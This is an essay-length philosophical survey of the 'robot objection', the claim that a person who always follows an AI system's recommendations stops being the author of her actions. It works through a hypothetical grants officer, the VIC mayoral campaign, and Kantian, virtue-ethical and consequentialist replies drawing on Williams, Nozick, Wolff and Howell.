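# The robot objection to AI decision-making: whether following an algorithm's decisions makes people mere executors

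## What it means to do what an AI system recommends

The robot objection to AI decision-making is the claim that a person who simply carries out what an AI system recommends stops being the author of her actions and becomes something like a machine that executes instructions. The name covers a family of arguments and is not tied to any one philosopher. Some go back to Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, who held that people ought to think for themselves. Others belong to the tradition of Aristotle, in which living well depends on exercising good judgement. The main replies come from consequentialists, who judge acts by their results and doubt that a person's own thinking is worth much if other people fare worse for it.

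The robot objection would still apply even if engineers and lawyers resolved two more familiar complaints about AI systems: that they make mistakes, and that nobody is held responsible for the damage.

Suppose a grants officer at a charitable foundation receives about forty applications a month from youth clubs, food banks and small theatres. The foundation has bought an AI system that processes each application, together with the budget and the applicant's record, and recommends whether to fund it, with a paragraph of reasons. The officer has the authority to override the system's recommendations but never has. She opens each file and approves the recommendation on the last line. Suppose also that the system is good enough that the money does about as much good as it would if she worked through every file herself. The applicants then have little to complain about. According to the objection,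 something has still gone wrong with the officer, because she has become an executor, someone who carries out a decision made by another person or a system without judging it herself.

### Five ways of using a system

Much depends on what she asks the system for. Say a village youth club wants £8,000 to mend its roof. The officer might ask only for facts, such as what roofers in the county charge and whether the club has filed its accounts. She might ask for the best arguments for and against paying, read them, and then decide. She might ask for a recommendation and weigh it as she would a colleague's opinion, sometimes rejecting it. She might always follow the recommendation, which is what she actually does. Or the foundation might connect the system to its bank account and let it pay or refuse the club without her.

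The robot objection mainly concerns the officer who always follows the system's recommendations. If the system only gives her facts and arguments, she still makes the decision, though it can influence her considerably by selecting which facts she sees. If the system pays the club directly, that raises serious questions about control and accountability, but it takes a task away from her without making her anyone's instrument.

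Weighing recommendations and automatically following them can look the same to an observer. Two officers may each approve all forty recommendations in a month, one because she checked them and agreed, the other because she approves whatever the system recommends. They would have treated a bad recommendation differently, but if all forty were good, their decisions won't show this.

Election officials have begun to draw a similar line in public policy. Before Israel's parliamentary election of 27 October 2026, the interim head of the country's Central Elections Committee argued in Mint's *Israel’s election overseer on how to stop AI distorting votes* that chatbots should explain policies and compare parties' verifiable positions, but decline to recommend a vote, because a recommendation involves judgements about values, credibility and trade-offs. Brazil's electoral court, according to the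 article, already forbids AI providers to recommend or rank candidates, even when users ask. The article opens with a relative of the official who had asked a chatbot which of his mother's dishes to eat and explained that he consulted it about everything, though that is not the same as doing everything it recommends.

### Agency, autonomy, delegation, deference

Agency can mean the capacity to act for reasons one has weighed, or the exercise of that capacity in a given choice. A person can have the capacity without exercising it. The officer who signs without reading still has it, since she could open the youth club's file tomorrow and think about it, but forty times a month she doesn't use it.

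Autonomy means governing one's own life and conduct, which involves more than making individual choices. Someone can weigh each decision herself and still be living out a plan that her parents made. Leaving a tax return to an accountant, however, doesn't prevent a person from running her own life. Kant used the word more strictly, to mean giving oneself the moral law. In his sense, a person who does the right thing only because somebody told her to is not acting autonomously.

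Delegation is handing a choice, or a class of choices, to another person or a system. Deference is believing or doing something because another says so, rather than because one sees the reasons for it. The foundation's trustees delegate when they let the officer award small grants on her own authority, and they can do that without sharing her opinions. Formally, nobody has delegated the decisions to the system, because the officer's signature still settles each one, but in practice she has delegated all of them by deferring every time.

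Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagined a phone app that answers moral questions the way a map app answers questions about streets, and asked why relying on it seems worse than relying on directions. On his definition, a belief is deferential only if someone else's belief continues to sustain it. If advice prompts someone to see the reason for herself, she is no longer deferring. So an officer who reads the system's reasons and signs because they convince her is not a mere executor, even though she signs the same decision as an officer who defers.

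Howell first distinguishes deference in action from deference in belief. If he always wears the shirt his wife picks without forming a view about which one looks best, he defers only in action. He would be deferring in belief if he took her word that plaid looks great on plaid when he can't see it himself.

He then sorts moral deference by how much of the moral work the other party does:

- In empirical deference a person accepts a moral conclusion because someone else knows the facts better. She comes to think that eating meat is wrong, say, on the word of someone who knows more about which animals can suffer. What she borrows is the science.
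- In derivative deference the adviser applies values that the person already holds. Howell's example is a believer who wonders whether to lie when his parents ask if they were good parents. He thinks lying is wrong and also thinks he must honour his father and mother, and he asks his priest which consideration wins. The priest works as a sort of "moral calculator". There is a murkier version in which the believer knows that the priest is using his values but has no idea which ones, or how the sum comes out.
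- In foundational deference the person takes on a new value. She asks the priest what is right and comes away with a commitment that she did not have before and that does not follow from any she had.

Howell finds empirical deference unproblematic, derivative deference somewhat troubling (more so the less the person understands the workings), and foundational deference the most troubling. He explains these differences by how deference relates to a person's virtue.

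The grants officer can defer in all three ways. If she accepts the system's estimate that £8,000 is a fair price for the roof, her deference is empirical. Suppose she and the foundation both want its money to reach poor districts and to pay for things that last. The roof will last, but the village is well off. If she lets the system balance the two aims, she defers derivatively, and also in ignorance if she can't tell how it weighted them. If the recommendations start to favour projects that help wild animals, whose interests neither she nor the foundation had ever counted, and she adopts that priority because the system recommends it, her deference has become foundational. An officer who reads only the last line of each file cannot tell in which of these ways she is deferring.

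Howell's analysis does not apply straightforwardly to the grants officer, because it deals with deference in belief and most of her deference is in action. She signs, and may have no opinion about the youth club at all. Howell allows that deference in action may be wrong in moral matters even if it is harmless with shirts, but he does not develop the point. Anyone who uses his analysis to criticize her has to explain what is wrong with acting on a verdict that one neither believes nor disbelieves.

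### Three moral theories

How bad her position looks depends heavily on the moral theory one brings to it.

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its outcomes are. A consequentialist considering the grants office will first ask what happens to the youth club and to the other applicants for the same money. Consequentialists disagree about what makes an outcome good. Some count only happiness, while others also count knowledge or freedom.

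In Kantian ethics, whether an act is right depends on the principle behind it. A person must act on a principle that a rational person could will everyone to follow, and must treat people as ends in themselves, never merely as means. On this view, an act has moral worth when the agent does it because she recognises it as her duty, so when she approves an AI system's recommendation, it matters a good deal whose reasoning led to the decision.

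Virtue ethics judges an action by what a person of good character would do in the circumstances. Aristotle thought that such a person needs practical wisdom, the trained ability to see what a situation requires and do it. People learn it through practice, much as they learn a craft, and an officer who never judges applications does not get that practice.

### Whether anyone does this

The grants officer is invented, and the executor may be too, but there is solid evidence that people take personal questions to AI systems. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, an Oxford Internet Institute report, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Among those who used them at least weekly, 31% did so very often or occasionally for personal and emotional support, an item that included asking for help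 with important decisions. On that item, 12% chose "very often" and 45% chose "never". Younger people were more likely to use them this way, and the odds fell by about a quarter with each extra decade of age. Practical use was much more common, with 91% of weekly users turning to chatbots very often or occasionally for tasks like drafting text and looking up facts.

Trust in chatbots varied by subject: 69% of respondents trusted them at least somewhat on legal matters, 67% on health, and 38% on personal relationships. For personal relationships, 90% trusted friends and family.

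Weekly users who seek this kind of support make up roughly a fifth of the whole sample, but the national share is probably lower. Enock and Margetts recruited their respondents through an online panel, and 93% of them had used a chatbot at least once. The report cites an Ipsos study for the BBC, also from 2026, in which only 58% of the UK public had done so and 35% were weekly users. If the Ipsos figure is nearer the truth, something like one adult in nine, which is still millions of people, is a weekly user who takes personal matters to a chatbot. However, the survey measured asking and trusting, not whether people followed the advice. Someone who uses a chatbot to talk through a quarrel may only want to hear the other side of the argument. Rates at which people act on AI advice have to come from experiments.

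Victor Miller, a library worker in Cheyenne, Wyoming, openly volunteered to be an executor when he ran for mayor in 2024. According to Thier (2024), in *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate*, Miller promised to govern through VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen), a chatbot he had built on OpenAI's technology, while he served as its "meat avatar". He would give VIC the relevant data and, he told Cowboy State Daily's *Meet VIC, Wyoming's First AI Candidate Running For Cheyenne Mayor* (2024), let it make every decision for the city. StateScoop described his own duties as cutting ribbons, kissing babies and signing the paperwork to make VIC's policies official.

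In his concession statement, Miller (2024) gave the name "Rationally Bound Delegates" to people who "commit to deferring 100% of their decision-making to AI systems", and called himself the first. He distinguished them from candidates who merely have AI assistance, which is close to the distinction between always following a recommendation and weighing it. He wanted the role because, he argued, human politicians are biased and self-interested. When Thier asked why he didn't simply run as himself, he answered that he was as much part of the problem as anyone.

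Digital Trends' *An AI is officially running to be mayor* quoted an email, generated by VIC, that described a "hybrid approach" in which Miller would be the de facto mayor and ensure that what they did was legal. Under that arrangement, Miller would still have had at least one ground for overriding VIC, because refusing to sign an unlawful order requires judging whether it is lawful.

The phrase "AI candidate" can also describe an arrangement different from his. In March 2026 two people stood for Colombia's Congress under the name Gaitana IA. A co-founder told The Bogotá Post (*Gaitana IA*) that the platform organises proposals from its human users and that at least a hundred people have to approve a decision. Representatives who carried out those decisions would have been deferring to other citizens.

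Miller and VIC lost the August 2024 primary with 327 of the 11,036 votes, about 3%. OpenAI had cut off VIC's access in June, saying that the campaign broke its terms of use, and Miller had quickly rebuilt the chatbot on the same service. Nover called the campaign a stunt in *The AI who lost an election*. That is a fair description of how it looked from outside, but Miller has continued the project in the two years since. He founded an organisation to promote AI government, began work on a custom system and in 2026 tried to put VIC on the ballot for the United States Senate.

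Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, rejected that filing on the ground that a candidate must be human, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Secretary of state rejects AI from registering for U.S. Senate* (2026). Gray said his office had told Miller to clarify on the form that he was human, and that Miller refused. A federal judge dismissed Miller's suit on 22 September 2026, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Judge denies Wyoming AI candidate* (2026), but did so without prejudice, which leaves him free to sue again. Miller's nephew Landon, aged 19, filed for a seat on Cheyenne's city council with the same plan to hand the decisions to VIC. In a news release reported by KGAB, Landon said that he "doesn't care about politics". Another candidate won the seat in November. Neither Miller has yet held an office that would show whether he would sign everything VIC produced.

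## The objection stated as an argument

If Victor Miller had won in Cheyenne and VIC had run the city well, the robot objection would still have applied to him. The objection can be set out in steps:

1. A person acts as an agent in a choice only if the choice comes from her own judgement of the reasons for and against it.
2. Someone who does what an AI system recommends because the system recommends it does not judge those reasons.
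3. So in those choices she is an executor.
4. Being an executor is a loss to her, even when the recommendation is right.
5. So she has a reason not to delegate those choices, and better results do not cancel it.

The first three steps resemble an older argument about political authority. The American philosopher Wolff (1970) doubted that any state has a right to obedience. In *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, he defined obedience as doing what someone tells you to do because he tells you to. As with deference in Howell's sense, a person who sees for herself that a command is right isn't obeying it. Wolff thought people should learn about their obligations as mathematicians learn from each other, by following the proof, rather than as people learn from an explorer, by taking his word about places they can't see. The grants officer treats the system like an explorer, although the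 youth club's file is open in front of her.

Step 2 depends on what counts as "the reasons". The objection counts only reasons that bear on the case itself, such as the state of the roof and the wealth of the village. The system's good record may give the officer an excellent reason to sign, but that is a reason to trust the system, and it would apply equally if the club wanted a minibus instead.

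Wolff's own examples show how fine this distinction is. He wrote that on a sinking ship he might do what the captain orders because everyone else is doing it and disobedience would cause confusion. He would follow a passenger for the same reason, so he isn't obeying the captain. But he did think he gave up autonomy when he committed himself to whatever treatment his doctor prescribed. The difference seems to be that on the ship he still decides whether to comply with each order, which the officer stopped doing long ago.

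If steps 1 and 2 are true, step 3 follows from what "executor" means. Being an executor does not excuse her, because on Wolff's view a person can give up her autonomy but not her responsibility for what she does.

According to step 5, better results do not *cancel* the reason against delegating, but they might still outweigh it. Suppose a woman has promised to meet a friend for lunch. If the friend calls it off, the promise no longer gives her any reason to go. If she misses lunch to drive an injured cyclist to hospital, the promise still gave her a reason to go, but the cyclist's need outweighed it, and she owes her friend an explanation. The weak conclusion of the robot objection is that there is some reason against being an executor, which a large enough gain could outweigh. The strong conclusion is that no gain could outweigh it.

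Steps 1 to 4 support only the weak conclusion. The strong one needs a further premise, such as that nobody may give up her own judgement, whatever the benefit, and even Wolff thought it obviously reasonable to follow one's doctor. But the weak conclusion can still matter in practice. The foundation's money does about as much good whether or not the officer works through the files, so even a slight reason would favour working through them, unless she has something better to do with the time. If the system's choices fed twice as many families as hers, a slight reason would not be enough to justify using hers instead.

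### What the officer loses

Someone who thinks that the officer has lost something might mean her choice, her authorship, her understanding or her answerability.

The officer still formally has a choice, because she can override the system. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) doubts that people in her position would do so very often, given the psychological and institutional pressure to conform. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warned that such supervisors may become "moral crumple zones", whose role is to take the blame for a system they only partly control. Still, the officer could refuse a recommendation, so if choice were all that mattered, her loss would be mild and easy to repair.

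She is the author of a decision if it expresses her own judgement and values. Her signature authorises the payment for the roof, but the youth club got the money instead of the food bank because of how the system weighed them. The philosopher Susan Wolf imagined an android whose programmer controls its every thought and movement, and concluded that it is "only a vehicle for carrying out the plans" of the programmer. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, a teaching page from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, replies that such an android is a remotely operated vehicle, so anyone who resents its pranks is right to resent the operator.

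The officer is not an android, since nobody controls her movements, and it is hard to identify an operator behind her. According to the teaching page, whatever a machine does traces back to the people who designed it, even when the result surprises them. On that view, the engineers made the grant decision, although they have never heard of the youth club. If that seems far-fetched, the alternative is that nobody made the decision.

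Understanding a decision is different from being its author. Suppose the officer signs first, then reads the system's reasons and sees why the roof deserved the money. She now understands a decision that she did not make. Another officer might fund a theatre on a hunch that she can't explain, and that decision would still be hers. Better explanations from the system would therefore help an officer understand a decision, but they would not make her its author if she read them only after signing.

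Answerability means being able to account for a decision to the people it affects, and to stand behind it. If the manager of the food bank rings to ask why she got nothing, the officer can read out the system's reasons. Susienka distinguishes reporting a conclusion like this from endorsing it. She argues that when a judge passes sentence or an insurer refuses to cover a life-saving treatment, the person affected deserves a human being who endorses the judgement in their case and appreciates what it will do to their life. She thinks this holds even if the AI system always agrees with human experts.

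Much of this loss falls on the person who receives the decision, although Susienka also thinks that decision-makers degrade themselves by outsourcing decisions, because they exercise less of their own agency and responsibility. She claims a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, and a refused grant is much less serious than a prison sentence. Even so, the officer is in an awkward position, because the foundation can still blame her for a bad grant but she has no answer of her own to give.

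Authorship fits the robot objection best. The officer still has her choice, a good explanation would give her understanding, and a lack of answerability wrongs the food bank at least as much as it harms her. But it isn't obvious that losing authorship is bad for her if the grants are good. Two philosophers writing in the 1970s, though not about AI advice, give some grounds for thinking the loss is bad for her.

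### Jim and the channel

In *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism and Bernard Williams attacks it. Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, and it judges outcomes by how happy people are. Williams argued that because consequentialists care about what happens and not about who brings it about, they must hold a person just as responsible for what she fails to prevent as for what she does. He called this negative responsibility and wrote that it reduces her to "a locus of causal intervention in the world", a place from which someone can change things.

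His best-known example concerns Jim, who is on a botanical expedition in South America when he finds soldiers in a small town's square with twenty people tied up against a wall. The captain explains that his men are about to kill these randomly chosen inhabitants to discourage protests against the government. Because Jim is an honoured visitor, the captain offers him the privilege of shooting one of them. If Jim accepts, the others will go free, but if he refuses, a soldier named Pedro will kill all twenty. Jim has no chance of overpowering the soldiers, and the captives are begging him to accept.

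A utilitarian will tell Jim to shoot and, in Williams's view, will find the answer obvious. She may add that Jim's horror at killing is squeamishness, one man's discomfort, which counts for almost nothing against nineteen lives. Williams replied that the horror expresses Jim's thought that shooting the man would be wrong, and that Jim doesn't regard it as a discomfort. If he learned to treat such thoughts as discomforts, he would lose his sense of who he is morally, which Williams called his integrity.

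People build their lives around what Williams called commitments, for instance to a person, a cause or a career. The utilitarian adds the satisfaction a person gets from a commitment to everyone else's satisfactions, and expects her to give it up if another action would produce a greater total. Williams complained that this makes her "a channel between the input of everyone's projects", her own included, and the decision with the best results.

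Williams nevertheless thought the utilitarian was probably right about Jim. He disagreed with her about George, an unemployed chemist with small children who opposes chemical and biological weapons. George can have a job in a laboratory that develops them, and if he turns it down, it will go to someone who will push the research harder. Williams thought it would be wrong to tell George to take the job. His argument supports the weak conclusion because it treats a commitment as a serious reason that other reasons sometimes outweigh.

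Williams's argument about integrity doesn't transfer neatly to the grants office. Jim isn't following anyone's advice, and a utilitarian who worked out every sum herself would still be a channel. Williams also accepted that for many ordinary projects it is perfectly reasonable to hear that they went through "the calculating device" and fell short. If the officer doesn't care much about roofs, she can approve a grant for one without damaging her integrity in his sense. It would be different if she had joined the foundation because she loves small theatres, and then turned down one theatre after another because the system recommended it.

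Williams also raises a problem for step 1. He doubted that Jim could reach a reasoned decision in that square, or that it would even be decent to try. He wrote that people very often just act, and he suspected that this is often a very good thing. A man who pulls a child out of the road hasn't weighed anything, yet nobody would call him an executor. So the "judgement" in step 1 has to include unreflective responses that come from what a person cares about. The officer's signature still doesn't count as judgement, because she isn't responding to anything in the file.

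### The result machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, came closer to isolating the loss by imagining a case in which the results stay the same. He began with a tank in which scientists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. He expected people to refuse to plug in for life, partly because they want to actually do these things and partly because they want to be a certain sort of person. So he added a transformation machine, which makes you whatever sort of person you would like to be, and then a result machine, which "produces in the world any result you would produce", such as a real novel that other people can read. He still found the machines disturbing, most of all for "their living of our lives for us". He suggested that perhaps people want to live their own lives, with "live" as an active verb.

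The result machine is the most direct support for step 4. It brings about everything you would have brought about, so if something is still missing, it must be your doing it yourself. John Stuart Mill had made a similar point with automatons in human form.

But Nozick did not defend his reaction at length. His passage is four paragraphs long, and *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) suggests that it may work as a Rorschach test, since different readers find different arguments in it. Nozick was also asking about a whole life, and in 1989 he allowed that the pleasures of an experience machine might be quite acceptable in limited doses. Someone who gave a result machine one tedious part of her job, and spent the afternoon teaching her daughter to swim, would not seem to have let it live her life for her. A person who hands over every important decision is much closer to the case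 that disturbed him.

The officer is also worse off in one respect than someone with Nozick's result machine. The machine produces what that person would have produced, so the outcome still depends on what they are like. The grants system may approve or refuse a grant when the officer would have done the opposite.

### Why the objection is hardest for consequentialists

Suppose that a system can reliably find the right act. A Kantian who learns from it what to do still has to do it from duty, and a follower of Aristotle still has to do it for the right reasons and in the right spirit. For a consequentialist, it makes no difference who worked out which act has the best outcome. Consequentialists recommend rules of thumb and good habits as a decision procedure, though neither is their criterion of rightness, because people are bad at predicting outcomes. That ignorance leaves people room for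 judgement, but once a system can find the best act, they can only comply or knowingly do worse.

The system doesn't have to be close to perfect. Suppose that each application either deserves funding or doesn't, that the system gets nine in ten right and the officer seven in ten, and that their mistakes are independent and equally costly. They will disagree on 34% of the applications, and the system will be right in about 79% of those cases. Unless the officer can tell which disagreements are the system's mistakes, she will do best to side with it every time.

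Negative responsibility adds to the difficulty. As Williams stated it, a person is responsible for a bad outcome if she knew it would happen unless she acted. He left open how much a utilitarian has to find out, but an officer with a reliable forecast in every file can't plead ignorance. Whenever she overrides the system, she is responsible for losing the good the money would have done.

A consequentialist might reply that there isn't always one best act. Two grants could be equally good, in which case the officer can toss a coin. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang describes choices where neither option is better but the two aren't equally good either, such as whether to become a physician or an architect. She calls such options "on a par" and says that nothing in how they compare makes it permissible to toss a coin between them. According to the *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's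 Institute for Ethics in AI, Chang thinks people can settle these choices by committing themselves, as when you commit to Harry and thereby make him the best person to spend your life with.

If the youth club's roof and a theatre's tour are on a par, the officer has something to decide even when the system has given her all the facts. She may not realise it, though, because a bare recommendation to fund the roof would hide that the choice was open. Chang argues that current AI design leaves no room for such choices, and Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents built to optimise several objectives at once cannot identify incommensurable options. Chang wants designers to build machines that recognise hard choices and bring a human in when they come up. She doesn't conclude that machines should never choose for people.

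Whether this helps a consequentialist depends on what she thinks is good. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz describes utilitarianism as a standard example of value monism, the view that only one thing is ultimately valuable and everything else can be measured by it. Pluralists think that there are several values, which conflict and can't be measured on a common scale. Queloz argues that the less neatly truths about value fit together, the less people can rely on language models to deliberate for them. A consequentialist who recognises several goods can use some of this argument, but the objection is hardest to escape for one who measures everything by well-being, because she can't use it.

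Some of the unease may be about maximising and have little to do with machines. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) found that consumers disapprove of algorithms making morally relevant trade-offs because they expect algorithms to maximise outcomes. The consumers also objected to human employees trained to decide in the same way. This fits Williams's complaint, which didn't involve a machine. But the consumers were judging how somebody else makes decisions, so the finding doesn't show whether that person loses anything by deciding this way.

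### Doctors, maps and officers

One reply to the whole argument is that people have always followed instructions. They take the pills their doctor prescribes, turn left where the map shows a left turn, and obey their officers in the army. If that doesn't make them robots, the reply goes, following an AI system shouldn't either.

Maps are the easiest case, because the driver has already decided where to go. Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, groups AI assistants with older aids to thought such as maps, notebooks and calculators. He quotes the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances as people become able to do more important things without thinking about them. Whitehead compared thinking to a cavalry charge, which an army should make only at decisive moments. The officer might follow that advice by letting the system check the budgets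 and saving her own effort for the difficult applications, but she lets it decide those too.

Danaher also points out that people are happy to leave their tax returns to an accountant, but a best man who gets someone else to write his speech seems disrespectful. He takes the speech example from the philosopher Michael Sandel. He also warns against using history to reassure ourselves. Socrates' complaint that writing would weaken people's memories seems quaint now because we know how well writing turned out, but we don't have that hindsight about AI assistants.

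The comparison with doctors is a stronger challenge to the argument. If it is reasonable to do whatever one's doctor prescribes, the strong conclusion can't be true of every choice. This doesn't refute step 4, because the patient may be giving something up for a good reason. But a patient follows her doctor about her own body, for the sake of her own health, and the doctor has thought about her case. In the grants office, the officer is in the doctor's position. The youth club applied to the foundation for a judgement on its roof, much as a patient goes to a doctor for a judgement on her knee. The fair comparison is with a doctor who hands over a system's prescriptions without looking at them, and her patients might well doubt that they need her.

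Wolff added that when he trusted his doctor about his health, he did not also make the doctor his legal counsellor. A chatbot can easily serve as someone's doctor, lawyer and marriage counsellor at once, so a habit of following it can spread to many more areas of life.

Orders are sometimes necessary because people have to act together. On Wolff's sinking ship, it matters more that everyone follows the same person than that he gives the best possible orders. Forty separate grants don't need such coordination. Soldiers are also a poor example for showing that following orders is harmless. Pedro is ready to kill twenty people for his captain, and Williams insisted on treating him as a man with intentions of his own.

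These comparisons refute the strong conclusion as a general rule, but they don't refute the weak one, especially for someone like the officer, who follows a system on questions of value and on other people's behalf when nobody else has judged the case.

### Where the replies disagree

Kantians and virtue ethicists defend step 4 for different reasons. Kantians argue that the executor fails to use her own reason. Virtue ethicists argue that she doesn't see why her act is right and gets no practice in judging.

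Consequentialists who put results for others first can deny step 4 if they think only well-being matters and the officer is perfectly happy. Or they can grant that she loses something but reply that her loss is trivial compared with a family's need for food. Other consequentialists count agency as one good among several. They accept step 4 and the weak conclusion, but reject the strong conclusion because they weigh her loss against the applicants' gains.

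Those who defend delegation as an exercise of autonomy dispute step 1. They argue that if the officer has thought carefully about which decisions to hand over and to what system, every grant reflects her own judgement, even though she hasn't judged each one.

It is also possible to accept every step and doubt that many people follow a recommendation only because the system made it.

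## The Kantian case: letting another do one's thinking

The Kantian complaint about the grants officer is that she can think for herself but lets something else do it for her. Kant made the same complaint about his contemporaries in *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784). He described how convenient it is to have a book that understands things for you, a pastor who serves as your conscience and a doctor who decides what you should eat. He added that you needn't think so long as you can pay. A single chatbot subscription can now fill most of these roles. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) points out that people ask chatbots for medical, mental health and legal advice.

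Kant called this condition immaturity, the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. He thought people were to blame for it when they had the understanding but lacked the courage to use it, and he attributed most cases to laziness and cowardice. But he also criticised the guardians, who frighten people with the dangers of walking alone, although anyone would learn to walk after a few falls. Freyenhagen (2026), in *Enlightening*, asks whether Kant can maintain that immaturity is people's own fault, given how much he says about the guardians. The same doubt applies to the officer, since it would be wrong to call her lazy if the foundation allows her four minutes per file and demands a written explanation for every override.

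*Kant on Enlightenment*, a chapter for the Oxford Handbook of Kant, finds two kinds of immaturity in Kant's images. A toddler in a wheeled baby walker isn't strictly walking, because he can't yet do it unaided. A child in leading strings, the reins Prussian adults used to steer their children, walks on his own legs but goes where the adult wants. The officer who reads only the last line of each file is like the toddler, while a colleague who studies the youth club's application, concludes that the roof can wait and signs anyway is like the child in leading strings.

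The essay supports the robot objection less than it first seems to, because Kant also told officials to obey. He wanted everyone to be free to criticise institutions in print, which he called the public use of reason. But someone who holds a post must sometimes act passively, as "part of the machine". An army officer must carry out orders without quibbling and a clergyman must teach his church's doctrine, though both may publish their objections. Kant had the state and its churches in mind, but by the same reasoning a foundation could instruct its staff to approve whatever the system recommends, as long as they could criticise the system publicly.

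The grants officer has had no such instruction. The foundation gave her the authority to override, so it presumably wants her judgement. Kant also set a limit on his permission to obey. A clergyman who found that his church's doctrine contradicted the essence of religion would have to resign, so he has to keep thinking about what he teaches. An officer who never opens a file can't notice when she has reached that limit.

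Kant objected most strongly to permanent arrangements. He argued that a synod of clergymen could not validly bind itself by oath to doctrines that could never be changed, and that a person may put off enlightening himself for a while but may not renounce it altogether. By that standard, it is worse to commit to deferring all of one's decisions to AI systems, as the delegate in Victor Miller's idea does, than to defer out of a habit that one could drop at any time, as the officer does.

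### Autonomy and heteronomy

Kant gave the theory behind the complaint in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), where he explained why it matters that a person does her duty because it is her duty. If she acts from some other motive, her good conduct is precarious, because a motive unrelated to morality will sometimes produce right acts but more often wrong ones.

Anyone can apply Kant's test of whether they could will that everyone follow their maxim, the principle they are acting on. Suppose a man wants to escape a difficulty by making a promise he doesn't intend to keep. If everyone did this, nobody would believe promises, and his own would be useless. He can work that out without consulting anyone. His own reason supplies the law he has to obey, so Kant regarded him as both its author and its subject, and called this autonomy.

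Heteronomy is the opposite of autonomy: the will takes its law from something other than its own reason. An obligation then always depends on wanting something else. Someone who tells the truth only to protect his reputation has no reason to tell it when he is sure nobody will discover the lie.

Most of Kant's examples of heteronomy involve a person's own desires rather than other people's instructions, so overriding the system doesn't make the grants officer autonomous. If she refuses the youth club because she is fond of theatres, she is acting on a desire, and that is heteronomy too. Kant even doubted that anyone can be certain of having acted purely from duty. For example, an officer who conscientiously works through all forty files may be doing it to feel important.

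The *Groundwork* also considers an adviser who never errs, God. Kant classed any morality derived from God's perfect will as heteronomy. He argued that we can't perceive that perfection directly, so we have to rely on our own moral concepts to recognise it. Even Jesus has to be compared with our ideal of moral perfection before we can call him good. Likewise, someone who trusts an AI system because it gives excellent moral advice must already have some idea of what excellent advice would be. Checking the system's record doesn't avoid the problem, since scoring it also requires a moral standard. But this shows only that somebody has to judge at some point, not that the officer has to judge every application.

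Kant thought that even the most ordinary understanding can easily get moral questions right, so people seldom need moral experts. That is more plausible for lying promises than for grants. The officer could will that everyone fund leaking youth clubs, and could also will that everyone fund food banks, so she can't use Kant's test of what she could will everyone to do to choose between them when she can't afford both. Kant also said that applying moral laws takes judgement sharpened by experience, and most of the difficulty in her job is in making that judgement.

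### The turnspit

In the passage that sounds most like the robot objection, from *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant argued against philosophers who believed that earlier causes determine everything we do, but who still called an action free if its immediate causes were the person's own ideas and desires. He called this a "wretched subterfuge", since the hands of a clock also move from causes inside the clock. If our freedom amounted to no more than that, he wrote, it would be the freedom of a turnspit, a clockwork device that turns meat over a fire by itself once someone has wound it up.

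The turnspit is therefore an image of determinism, not obedience. If the comparison holds, it holds equally for an officer who reads every file and one who reads none. A few pages later, Kant compared a person whose actions all trace back to God with an automaton built by the French inventor Vaucanson, whose movements begin inside it but have their ultimate cause in "a foreign hand". This is closer to the case of the officer, who moves her own pen while the decision comes from elsewhere, but Kant was still writing about determinism, with God as the foreign hand.

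Kant himself thought that people are free regardless, and that we could still maintain a man was free even if we knew him well enough to predict his conduct as reliably as an eclipse. A Kantian therefore can't hold that the officer has literally turned into a machine, however predictable her signature has become. She is a free person who isn't using her freedom, so she can be blamed in a way that a turnspit can't.

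### Why the right act isn't her achievement

These texts support an argument for step 4 of the robot objection, the claim that being an executor is a loss even when the recommendation is right. An act has moral worth only if the person does it on a principle she has made her own because she sees that it is right. The officer's principle is to do what the system recommends. It contains nothing about need or fairness, and she would have refused the youth club on the same principle if the system had recommended refusal. Her principle therefore doesn't explain why funding the roof was right, so she deserves no moral credit for the decision, even though it was a good one.

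The system may not deserve moral credit either. Wright (2023) argues in *Humanity Compatible* that engineers can program a machine to do what is right but not to choose it freely because it is right. If so, the roof grant is a right act with no moral worth for anybody. A person who cares only about results will not see what is missing. Kant argued that good results, including other people's happiness, could have come about through other causes, without the will of a rational being. An AI system that awards grants well is one such cause.

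One weak point in the argument is Kant's remark that motives unconnected with morality more often lead people to do wrong. That may be true of greed or fear, but an officer who follows a system that is right more often than she is will do wrong less often. The Kantian therefore can't object that she is likely to do wrong, and has to hold that it matters in itself whether a person's own reasons connect with what makes her act right. The argument gives little reason to accept this to someone who doesn't already believe it.

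The officer might also have a better principle than the one assumed in the argument. Kant held that people have a duty to further one another's ends, and that a good will is more than a wish because it involves "the summoning up of all the means" in our control. Suppose she resolves to help the people who need it most and uses the system because it finds them better than she can. She could will everyone to adopt that principle. If she refused to consult the system, she would put her pride in her own judgement ahead of the applicants.

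This reply works best when she has already decided what she is trying to achieve. If she has a view about how much a theatre matters compared with a food bank, and she uses the system to find the grants that would serve that view, the grants express her principle. If she leaves the comparison to the system as well, she has only a general wish to help people, and the system determines what counts as helping. The reply also depends on her actually holding this principle. If she signs because it is quicker, it doesn't help her that she could have had a nobler reason.

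### Doing what one is told

Wolff built his case against the state on Kant's idea of autonomy. An autonomous man, he wrote, may do what another person tells him, but "not because he has been told to do it". Wolff thought such a person has to gain knowledge, examine his motives, predict outcomes and criticise principles. He compared people who consistently avoid this work to overgrown children.

Applying this to AI systems takes some care, because Wolff was writing about commands. Someone who issues a command claims a right to obedience, and whoever accepts the command thinks they owe that obedience. Nobody thinks they owe obedience to a grants system, so the officer has not submitted to an authority as a king's subject does. But the officer has formed no opinion of the youth club's application, whereas a subject who complains about a tax but pays it has at least formed an opinion of the tax.

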